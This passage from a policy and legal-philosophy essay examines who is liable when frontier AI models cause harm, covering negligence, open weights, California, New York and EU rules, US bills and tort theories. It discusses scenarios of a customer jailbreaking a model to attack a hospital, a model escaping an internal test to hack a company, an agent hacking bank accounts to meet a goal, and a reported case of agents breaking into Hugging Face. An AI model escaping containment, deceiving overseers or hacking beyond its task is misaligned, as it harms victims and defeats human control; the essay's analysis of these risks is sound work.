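But sometimes the developer knows much less. If another company builds an app on the model, the developer may see requests from thousands of people under that company's account, much as Cox sold connections to smaller internet providers without knowing their subscribers. An attacker can also split the work into harmless-looking steps across several accounts. Twitter could delete accounts and still won, so continuing control is not decisive. But such control makes it harder to argue that a developer could have done nothing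 about a misuser, especially one its own monitoring had flagged.

### Open weights

The gun comparison works better for open weights, since the developer has no control over the copies. Anyone who removes the refusals has also deliberately made the model more dangerous. Meta's point about the number of people involved is also strongest here, because strangers may modify a model several times before anyone misuses it.

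Supporters of open release add that it helps defenders. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote in 2024 that security specialists generally think open-source security tools do more good than harm, and that attackers will often get such tools anyway. That judgment concerned conventional tools and may not hold for a model that can carry out an attack by itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open-source models would match his company's newest hacking capabilities within a year and a half. If he is right, a US developer that withholds its weights may delay attackers only briefly, and victims will find it harder to prove that any one release made a difference.

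However, a developer that releases weights has chosen to give up control. It could have tested how easily users could remove the refusals, waited until defenders had repaired the most serious flaws, or kept the model hosted. It would be odd to excuse the developer because it cannot stop misuse now, if it could have foreseen that problem when it decided to publish. A limited duty could therefore cover only the decision to release, leaving responsibility for later modifications with the people who make them. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive instead excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services may not qualify for this exclusion.

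### The hospital example when the misuser is responsible

In version A, a customer gets around the refusals and attacks a hospital. If developers owe no duty to prevent misuse, the judge dismisses the patients' claim against the developer, and they can sue only the attacker or perhaps the hospital, if its security was poor. Police may never identify the attacker, and he probably could not pay if they did. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook (2026) suggests making it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. This would let prosecutors charge someone like this customer for the jailbreak itself, but it would not pay for the patients' treatment.

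Under a limited duty, the patients could sue if the developer kept serving the customer after its monitoring system had flagged his account, or if the developer had advertised the model as a way to attack networks. They would lose if he was a new customer who had given no sign of what he intended, even if the developer had left out a cheap filter that would have stopped him. A court applying ordinary negligence might well find for the patients in that last case.

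In version B, the model escapes from an internal test and breaks into another company, so there is no misuser to hold responsible. The developer cannot rely on Ng's argument either, because the developer itself was using the model. Someone who would excuse developers for every crime a customer commits could consistently hold this developer liable for careless containment.

The argument is also weak when a customer gives a model an innocent instruction and the model breaks the law to carry it out. In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. The user did not choose the crime and may not have been able to predict it. Krook notes that people often describe generative AI as a tool whose harm depends on the user, and argues that this no longer fits agents, which pursue a goal with little supervision. Krook would still hold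 users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so a user who knew that agents sometimes behave this way might be liable for the theft. Krook would also make developers liable for harm to the public and for systemic risks.

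## The case for duties set in advance by law

Under all the views so far, nobody outside an AI company decides what it should have done about a dangerous capability until someone has suffered harm and sued. Legislators could decide earlier, as they already do for tigers. A British keeper needs a licence, and most Americans may no longer acquire a tiger. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed AI laws that apply before anyone is hurt, but most of the American laws require developers to publish and report information rather than to prevent harm.

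### Why lawsuits may come too late

Fathom imagines a juror deciding whether an AI company acted reasonably ten years earlier, when it chose tests and safeguards in a field with few settled methods. The field will have changed so much by then that the verdict probably won't tell companies what reasonable care requires at that point. This is less of a problem in speeding cases, because roads and cars change slowly and most jurors drive. Fathom would keep the standard of reasonable care but have experts continually update its requirements, so that developers can find out in advance whether they meet them. Injured people could still sue.

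Ramakrishnan also wants regulation, although he is the main defender of the negligence standard. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed rules might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks they are appearing, and that lawsuits cannot be the main way to deal with them.

One of his reasons is that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, even though society relies heavily on them for both. Another is that a developer facing ruin may take more risks, which he calls gambling for resurrection.

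Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets and expects to owe $8 billion for an accident that has already happened. (The figures are invented.) It could rush out a new model, with a 20 percent chance of earning $10 billion and an 80 percent chance of causing another $10 billion of harm. A company with the same assets and no debts would refuse, because the release would leave its owners with $15 billion one time in five and nothing otherwise. That is worth $3 billion on average, less than the $5 billion they already have. The indebted company's owners expect to be left with nothing if they don't release the model, so they would gain from a one in five chance of keeping $7 billion.

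Ramakrishnan thinks negligence weakens this temptation somewhat, because the developer might still win the first case and would not want to look reckless to the jury. He also suggests that legislatures could make a developer that injured someone pay extra damages if it had not tried to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, they could hold its directors personally liable for leaving out a safeguard that a comparable developer used. But he doubts that such changes would be enough, because any exposure to liability gives a company some reason not to look for dangers.

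He concludes that the law should require developers to investigate and reduce the risks of their models, and give officials or independent experts the power to check their work before anyone is hurt. In an article with Dean Ball, he described options for such a law, ranging from disclosure rules to the close supervision that governments apply to nuclear plants.

### Rules that age and regulators who know less

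Specific rules can go out of date quickly. California's main AI safety law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this count includes later fine-tuning. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, so the threshold could miss a smaller model that specialises in breaking into networks and cover a larger one that is harmless. The California Legislature acknowledges in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

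Officials can keep a threshold up to date if the legislature lets them. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new Act, and California's Department of Technology has to review SB 53's definitions every year and recommend changes. A general duty to take reasonable care goes out of date much more slowly, but it leaves developers unsure what they have to do, which is what Fathom complained about.

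A harder problem is that regulators know less than developers. Ramakrishnan thinks the same is true of almost everyone, including academic experts in machine learning. Outside testers help, but many used to work at the companies whose models they test, and some probably still own shares. They also depend on those companies for access, so they have a reason not to annoy them. A legal right of access would remove that reason, but not the conflict of interest that comes from owning shares.

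*We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, doubts that state attorneys general have the expertise to enforce AI laws, or that there are enough qualified auditors. It also warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of making their models safer. Large companies have compliance departments to handle the paperwork, but small ones may struggle with it.

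But the commentary is just as sceptical about judges, and a jury usually knows less than a specialist agency. An agency can also ask for another test, whereas a jury has to work with the evidence from one accident. However, a regulator's mistake affects every developer at once, while a mistaken verdict directly affects only one. The case for regulation is therefore stronger when officials require developers to test their models and report the results than when officials choose the safeguards.

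### California's move from reasonable care to disclosure

SB 1047 would have written a duty of care into California law. The final text covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before releasing one, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, and then take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. This would have dealt with Weil's complaint that courts rarely question the decision to release.

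Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

A year later he signed SB 53, also by Scott Wiener. Like the earlier bill, it covers only very large models, but it has no general duty of care. In his signing statement he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, as the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025) reports.

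The main provision is section 22757.12 of the *California Business and Professions Code* (2025). A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, and the security of its model weights. Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and describing how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

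The developer therefore writes most of its own rules, and the state can punish it for breaking them. This partly avoids the problem of ignorant regulators, because the people who know most about the model choose the safeguards. But the law sets no minimum, so a cautious developer that promises a lot is more exposed to penalties than one that promises little. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

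The legislators seem to have known that SB 53 left out a general duty of care. Its findings state that the aim is more transparency, but that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

According to the California Legislature's analysis *SB 53*, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They normally have 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is so narrow that the developer might have nothing to report in version B, where a model escapes from an internal test and breaks into another company. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

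In version A, the hospital attack would probably be too small to count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The patients couldn't claim compensation under SB 53 in any case, because only the attorney general can enforce these duties. They could still use the developer's framework as evidence in a negligence case, for example if the developer had promised to suspend flagged accounts and didn't.

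The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The hypothetical filter in the negligence example cost $2 million a year, so a developer that cared only about this penalty might prefer to break a promise once. Developers may worry more about bad publicity and later lawsuits.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act changed in much the same way before it took effect. In 2025 AI Frontiers described a bill with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended Act relies on published frameworks and incident reports, as California's law does.

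The RAISE Act is stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois has its own frontier safety law, SB 315. Congress may replace parts of it, along with parts of the California and New York laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that, according to the office of one of its sponsors, a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would turn the three states' rules into federal ones.

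### Outside experts and safe harbours

California has also tried to bring in independent experts. SB 813 began as a safe harbour. According to AI Frontiers, the 2025 bill would have protected AI developers from liability if they met standards set by third parties. Fathom promoted the idea, and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source.

A safe harbour gives developers a strong reason to submit to outside checks and lets them know their legal position before they release a model. But if the standard turned out to be too weak, the injured would bear the losses. In version A, a developer with a certificate might owe the patients nothing, even if its own later tests showed that the certified filter no longer worked. The experts might also become lenient if developers could choose and pay them, as happened with credit rating agencies before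 the 2008 financial crisis. Legislators could reduce these problems by letting patients rebut the certificate with evidence of carelessness, but developers would then have less certainty.

The bill changed considerably in the legislature. An analysis by the California Assembly describes a version with a state commission that would have set both minimum and more demanding safety standards. Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework. His office says the Government Operations Agency will direct a system of independent verification organisations, which must have suitable expertise and will assess AI models. The law takes effect in January.

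At the same time, Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. That may help with the shortage of trustworthy auditors, but neither law requires a developer to hold back a model that an auditor thinks is dangerous. An unfavorable assessment would matter mainly in a later lawsuit, where a developer that had ignored it would find it hard to claim it had been careful.

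In those later lawsuits, another California law, AB 316, has since January 2026 barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create a duty. In version B, the developer could not argue that the model acted on its own, but it could still argue that it had contained the test carefully or that the harm was unforeseeable.

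### The European Union

EU law comes closer to requiring developers to prevent harm. Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, and assess and mitigate the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models against theft and tampering.

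The duty to mitigate is the main difference between EU law and SB 53. A developer could break EU law if it found a dangerous capability, described it honestly and did nothing more, even if it had kept all its own promises.

Article 55 doesn't say how much mitigation is enough, so the Commission relies on a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance. One that refuses, as Meta did, has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. The Code names four risks that signatories must always consider:

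- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over a model
- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories to the Code must decide in advance what level of risk they would accept and explain why. If a model exceeds that level, they must reduce the risk before going ahead, which may mean restricting the model or not releasing it. Experts can revise the Code without amending the Act, so it resembles what Fathom wants. But developers still choose their own limits, so the Code's effect depends largely on whether the Commission's AI Office is willing and able to challenge them.

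Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, which is much harder to treat as a cost of doing business than a $1 million penalty in California.

Article 55 does not provide compensation for victims, who would turn to the new Product Liability Directive. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the directive should make claims over defective AI software easier from December 2026. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, if the manufacturer broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the case is so technical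 that proof would be excessively difficult.

The patients in version A could argue that a model is defective if a simple jailbreak gets past its safeguards. The directive would also help them with the intervening act, because another person's part in causing the damage does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defect that also caused it. A defect would be harder to prove if an unusually skilled attacker got past good safeguards, since a product can be as safe as people may expect without being perfectly safe. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the hospital could not recover its lost fees, and the outside company in version B could not claim either.

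### What each law requires

The table compares these laws. It includes SB 1047, which never took effect, because it shows what California gave up.

| Law | Trigger | What the developer must do | Who checks | Penalty | Prevention or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Model took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Take reasonable care against critical harm; withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Outside auditors and attorney general | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Prevention |
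| California SB 53 | Model took over 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow its own framework; report incidents | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Disclosure, plus keeping its own promises |
| New York RAISE Act | Largest models and developers, much as in California | Publish and follow its own framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Disclosure, plus keeping its own promises |
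| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer chooses an outside assessment | Cooperate with the assessors | Verification organisations and registered auditors | None for declining an assessment | Voluntary checking |
| California AB 316 | Someone sues over harm from AI | Nothing in advance; cannot blame the AI's autonomy | Courts | Ordinary damages | Neither |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Model has systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test; assess and mitigate risks; report incidents; secure the model | AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Both |
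| EU Product Liability Directive | Defective product harms a person | Pay compensation | National courts | Compensation | Neither, but liability may deter |

The thresholds for the general duties in these laws depend mostly on computing power, a company's size or its decision to seek an assessment. Discovering that its model is dangerous does not by itself bring a developer under any of these laws. What the developer knows matters later, when it has to decide what to report and which safeguards its framework or Article 55 requires.

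### Liability bills in Congress

Congress has passed no general law on what AI developers owe to strangers. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings.

Hawley gained a new argument when the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and models. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, he said that AI companies should pay for harm from faulty products as other manufacturers do (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wanted more public disclosure about capabilities, safeguards and incidents. He warned that agents now work too fast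 for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use other AI systems to watch them. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, as Graham (2026) reported on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes two main rules, both building on the existing federal law against hacking. Someone who knowingly runs an agent would be liable if it recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

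The rule for developers resembles the scienter rule for dogs, except that a developer with reasonable safeguards would pay nothing. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley said "if you break it, you pay for it" should apply to AI companies. His bill sets a weaker standard, closer to negligence, with prison as a possible penalty.

The bill would help most in version B. A statute based on hacking law could cover the outside company's financial losses, which tort law often does not. Juries and prosecutors would still have to decide afterward what "reasonable safeguards" meant. Fathom's objection to lawsuits would therefore apply to the bill too, and more seriously, because anyone who guessed wrong could be guilty of a crime.

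Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would also let people sue over hacking by AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### Federal duties before harm

Senate negotiators also considered a duty of care that the government could enforce before an accident. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that the commerce secretary would be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were discussing a way for the government to block an unsafe model, with a role for the federal courts. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable steps.

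That proposal would have gone well beyond SB 53, but the talks stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, said the committee would not act before the November election.

Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a more detailed bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the largest models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. These duties resemble those in the state laws, with compulsory checking added. Crowell & Moring also describe a power for the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Such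 an order could stop a dangerous internal test, which few other proposals would do, but only if the secretary heard about the test in time.

An earlier draft from the same two members would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and made them liable for up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A month-long violation could therefore have cost about thirty times California's maximum for a single violation.

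None of these bills has become law. Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that there was no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain. President Trump, who can veto any bill, has encouraged the industry to police itself. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

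### Attempts to override state law

Congress can preempt state laws, meaning it can replace or block them with federal law, and technology companies have asked it to do so for AI. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that companies need one consistent standard and that conflicting rules are hardest on small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replies that states can try different approaches while Congress does nothing. He objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI." The same objection could apply to detailed state laws, which also become outdated, but a state can amend its own laws and could not amend a federal freeze.

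Attempts to preempt state AI laws have mostly failed so far. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

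In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules and so give way to them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that neither the order, the framework nor the proposed statement is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that presidents and agencies cannot abolish state laws on their own.

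Federal pressure can still stop a state bill without a federal statute. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House told the state Senate's leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it did not pass the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act would preempt less than the moratorium. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main areas that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. In November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).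 AP reported in December that lawmakers still disagreed about whether to preempt state standards at all.

The bill as introduced also preserves generally applicable state law. Ordinary negligence law seems to qualify, so the patients in version A could probably still sue the developer in state court even if Congress took over the rules on frameworks and reports.

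## Whether the tiger comparison shows that knowledge creates a duty

People who compare AI developers to the keepers of tigers usually have a moral point in mind as well as a legal one. They mean that a company which knows its model is dangerous owes it to everyone else to prevent the harm, whatever the statutes say. Tigers are an odd example to choose for this, because a tiger's keeper is liable whether or not he knew that the animal was dangerous. For dog owners, liability under the old common law does depend on what they knew. The moral argument is easier to judge as a list of premises:

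1. The developer created the danger by training the model.
2. It knows about the danger, because its own tests revealed it.
3. It can control the danger, by restricting the model or not releasing it.
4. It gains from the model.
5. It exposes people to the danger who never agreed to the risk.
6. Therefore, it must prevent the harm.

The conclusion could mean that the developer must take every reasonable step to prevent harm or, more strictly, that it must make sure no harm happens and pay if any does. In version A of the hospital example, a customer gets around a model's refusals and attacks a hospital. A developer that had installed every reasonable safeguard would have met the milder duty, but would still owe the patients money under the stricter one.

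### Removing the premises one at a time

Knowledge by itself creates a weak duty at most. Suppose an outside researcher tests a hosted model and discovers that it can break into hospital networks. She knows what the developer knows, but she did not create the danger. Most people would expect her to tell someone, but few would make her compensate the patients if she kept quiet and a criminal later attacked a hospital. Choi notes that some US courts have said a passer-by has no duty to rescue a stranger.

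Creating a danger makes a large difference to what a person must do about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a woman who has poisoned a teapot from which one man drinks every afternoon. She can either warn him or save five strangers from drowning. Someone who had nothing to do with the poison should save the five, but the philosopher Nathan Hanna thinks the woman must warn the man, because otherwise she will have killed him.

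The case may seem so clear because she meant to kill him. But suppose she put the poison in his tea thinking it was sugar. Once she reads the label, she has a duty to warn him, even though she did nothing wrong and gains nothing from the tea. In a case like this, knowledge does seem to create a duty, provided that she caused the danger and can still do something about it.

Her duty has limits. Hanna adds that she may not drive over an innocent, unconscious person who is blocking the only road to deliver her warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. Similarly, a developer that discovers a dangerous ability after posting a model's weights online should warn people and help them protect themselves, but it probably may not break into strangers' computers to delete their copies of the model.

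Nobody can blame a person for failing to warn someone in danger if she has no way of reaching him, unless she knowingly gave up the means of warning him. A developer knowingly gives up such means when it releases the weights of a model it knows to be dangerous.

The premise about gain adds little to the case for a duty of care, since a charity that trained a model to find software flaws and gave it away would have just as much reason to guard against misuse as a company that sold one. Gain seems to matter more when nobody could reasonably have prevented an accident and someone has to bear the cost, because it seems fair that whoever takes the profits should also take the losses.

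Consent matters more directly. If a company invites a developer to test a model on its network and the model deletes some files, the company has a much weaker complaint than a hospital that lost files without agreeing to any test.

Creation, knowledge and control together make a good case for a duty to act. They do not show that the woman must pay if she does everything she can to warn the man and he drinks the tea anyway, though a tiger's keeper does have to pay in the equivalent situation. The developer is harder to excuse than the woman because it releases the model after learning of the danger.

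### Risks that only one side imposes

George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) is the best-known attempt to explain why a careful person should sometimes pay for harm they cause. Fletcher, an American legal scholar, argues that people can claim compensation for injuries from nonreciprocal risks, which are "greater in degree and different in order" than those the victim imposes on the defendant. Neighbours who keep ordinary pets put each other at about the same risk, so the risks cancel out. Someone who keeps a wild animal puts his neighbours at a risk that they don't impose on him. By the same reasoning, an airline should pay for damage its plane causes on the ground even if it was careful, but this argument doesn't apply between two planes that collide in mid-air, because each put the other at equal risk.

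An AI developer that sells a model able to break into networks exposes a hospital to the risk of a cyberattack, while the hospital poses no comparable risk to the developer. This would be true even if every technology company sold such models, because the hospital still would not. Fletcher discusses an English case in which a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. If the reservoir had been in textile country, among many other mills and dams, the owners would all have threatened each other with flooding, and strict liability would have achieved little. Two AI companies that test dangerous agents on the open internet may pose similar risks to each other. But Fletcher's test protects outsiders such as the hospital better than the legal rule on common activities, under which a danger can start to count as ordinary once enough firms sell it.

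Knowledge matters less in this theory than in the six-step argument. Fletcher separates the victim's right to compensation from the fairness of making a particular defendant pay. A defendant may have an excuse if he could not have known of the risk. In one case, a man honked his horn in dense fog to warn a tug away from the shore. The tug's captain happened to be expecting a similar signal to guide him into port, so he steered towards the noise and ran aground. The man had an excuse because nobody could expect him to know about the captain's signal. Fletcher gives the same explanation for the dog cases in which courts refused to hold owners strictly liable because they had no reason to know that their dogs were vicious.

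If Fletcher is right, the developer's obligation to compensate people comes from the unequal risk it imposes on them, and a test result only removes the excuse of ignorance. This account also explains why a dog owner's liability depends on what the owner knew and a tiger keeper's does not, since the keeper could hardly claim to be unaware of the danger. Someone injured by a capability that no test could have revealed might get nothing from the developer, but Fletcher suggests that victims of excused risks might have priority in a public insurance scheme.

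Fletcher's theory doesn't show that the developer must prevent the harm. He says that a person who imposes an unequal risk owes compensation to anyone it injures, but that this alone does not entitle others to stop him. Society may need some people to bear more risk than others. On this view, a developer may release a dangerous model as long as it pays for the damage. Anyone who thinks the developer should withhold the model needs a further argument, such as Posner's point that a keeper should seriously consider getting rid of his tiger.

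Heidi Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, thinks the theory fails even as an account of compensation. She reads it as a theory of unfair gain, in which the person who imposes a risk benefits at other people's expense. If a neighbour brings home an ocelot, a wild cat, his unfair gain begins that day and ends when he leaves the gate open and it mauls a child. He gains nothing from the mauling. The logical remedy would be to charge him for keeping the ocelot, even if it never hurts anybody, so that people are "taxed for risks, not sued for harms." She also argues that ignorance should not excuse him, just as someone who takes an umbrella by honest mistake still has to give it back.

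Her criticism matters for the fourth premise. A developer earns money from a dangerous model as soon as customers start paying for it, and normally loses money if there is an attack. The developer's gain is therefore at least as good a reason to charge it in advance, perhaps through compulsory insurance, as to let victims sue it afterwards. Weil's proposed damages for near misses are closer to charging in advance, since developers would pay for catastrophes that did not happen, but somebody must still suffer a smaller injury first.

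Sometimes a defendant gains from the act that causes the damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), which both Fletcher and Hurd discuss, a captain kept his ship tied to a dock through a two-day storm, and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that putting to sea would have been unreasonable, but made the ship's owner pay because he had deliberately used someone else's property to protect his own.

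Developers can be in a similar position. In the earlier negligence example, it was reasonable to leave out a filter for hacking requests, given the work that security researchers would have lost. But leaving it out also saved the developer $2 million a year and left hospitals with a risk that the developer knew about and could have reduced. The reasoning in *Vincent* suggests that the developer should pay for the attacks that the filter would have stopped, even though the developer was right not to install it.

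Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects the priority that Fletcher gives to unequal risk. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. Both would usually favour the patients in version A, who could do nothing about the attack. They would favour a hospital less if it had ignored the developer's warning about a flaw in its software, or had saved a lot of money by using the same model.

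### When another person chooses the harm

The Oxford legal philosopher Tony Honoré defends an even broader idea of responsibility in *Responsibility and Fault* (1999). He thinks that intervening in the world is enough to make someone responsible for what follows. People take on certain risks when they act, so responsibility can be a matter of luck. Whether it brings blame or legal liability is a separate question. On this view, the developer would be responsible for what people do with its model even if it had tested the model thoroughly and found nothing.

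Holding people responsible for the results of their interventions has some appeal, because people are happy to take credit on the same basis. A company that boasts when a customer uses its model to design a drug cannot easily say that it has nothing to do with another customer's attack. But *Book Review Responsibility and Fault by Tony Honore* points out that people are always intervening in the world, whether by acting or by failing to act, so on this theory they are always responsible for something. The theory therefore needs some limit.

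Honoré and H.L.A. Hart argued that an outcome belongs to the last person who deliberately set out to bring it about, and not to those who merely made it possible. Honoré defends this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* with the example of a student who passes an exam. Her parents, teachers and doctor may all have made it possible, but if they shared equally in the success, it would no longer be specially hers. By the same reasoning, the attack on the hospital belongs to the attacker, but the developer would also have to give up most of the credit for the drug.

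In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers draws on psychology experiments to argue that deliberate choices and abnormal events strongly influence what people identify as a cause. This supports Hart and Honoré's account as a description of ordinary judgement. Critics reply that the way people explain an event need not determine who should pay for it. They prefer to ask directly who ought to bear a particular risk.

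Another of the encyclopedia's examples shows that responsibility can depend on how we describe that risk. Someone wrongfully blocks a path, so a walker has to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. If she falls in, the person who blocked the path seems responsible. If a passer-by throws her in, most people would blame the passer-by. But being thrown in could be described as a different risk from falling in, or as part of the same one. The risk is easier to describe in the case of a model that can break into networks, because a deliberate attack is the main danger that the tests revealed.

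Honoré also accepts that people can be responsible for harm they did not cause. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he explains that the owner of a dangerous dog and the employer of a careless worker have to pay because they bear the risk of what the dog or the worker does. So even if the attacker alone caused the patients' injuries, the developer might still owe the patients compensation. That would require a reason why the developer should bear the risk, perhaps that it profits from the model or can insure against attacks more easily than patients can. The tiger comparison shows only that the law already assigns this kind of risk to some people, not why the developer should be one of them.

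### Doing harm, allowing it and making it possible

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland distinguish between doing, allowing, and enabling harm. Suppose a cart rolls down a hill and injures Bill. On their account, Sue does harm if she pushed the cart, allows harm if she failed to put a rock in its way, and enables harm if she removed a rock that would have stopped it. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, explains that in their view people must accept greater burdens to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, and greater burdens still to avoid doing it.

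They found that everyone agrees Sue harms Bill when she pushes the cart, even if she had no idea he was there. Opinions vary when she removes the rock, and people are much more likely to say she harmed him if she knew he would be badly hurt and could easily have left the rock alone. Knowledge therefore seems to matter most when someone makes a harm possible without directly doing it, as a developer does when a customer uses its AI to attack a hospital.

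It describes version B less well, where the developer's own model escapes from a test and breaks into another company. The developer started the model running, similar to how Sue pushed the cart. The developer's knowledge therefore matters less to whether the developer did the harm, though it may still affect how much blame the developer deserves.

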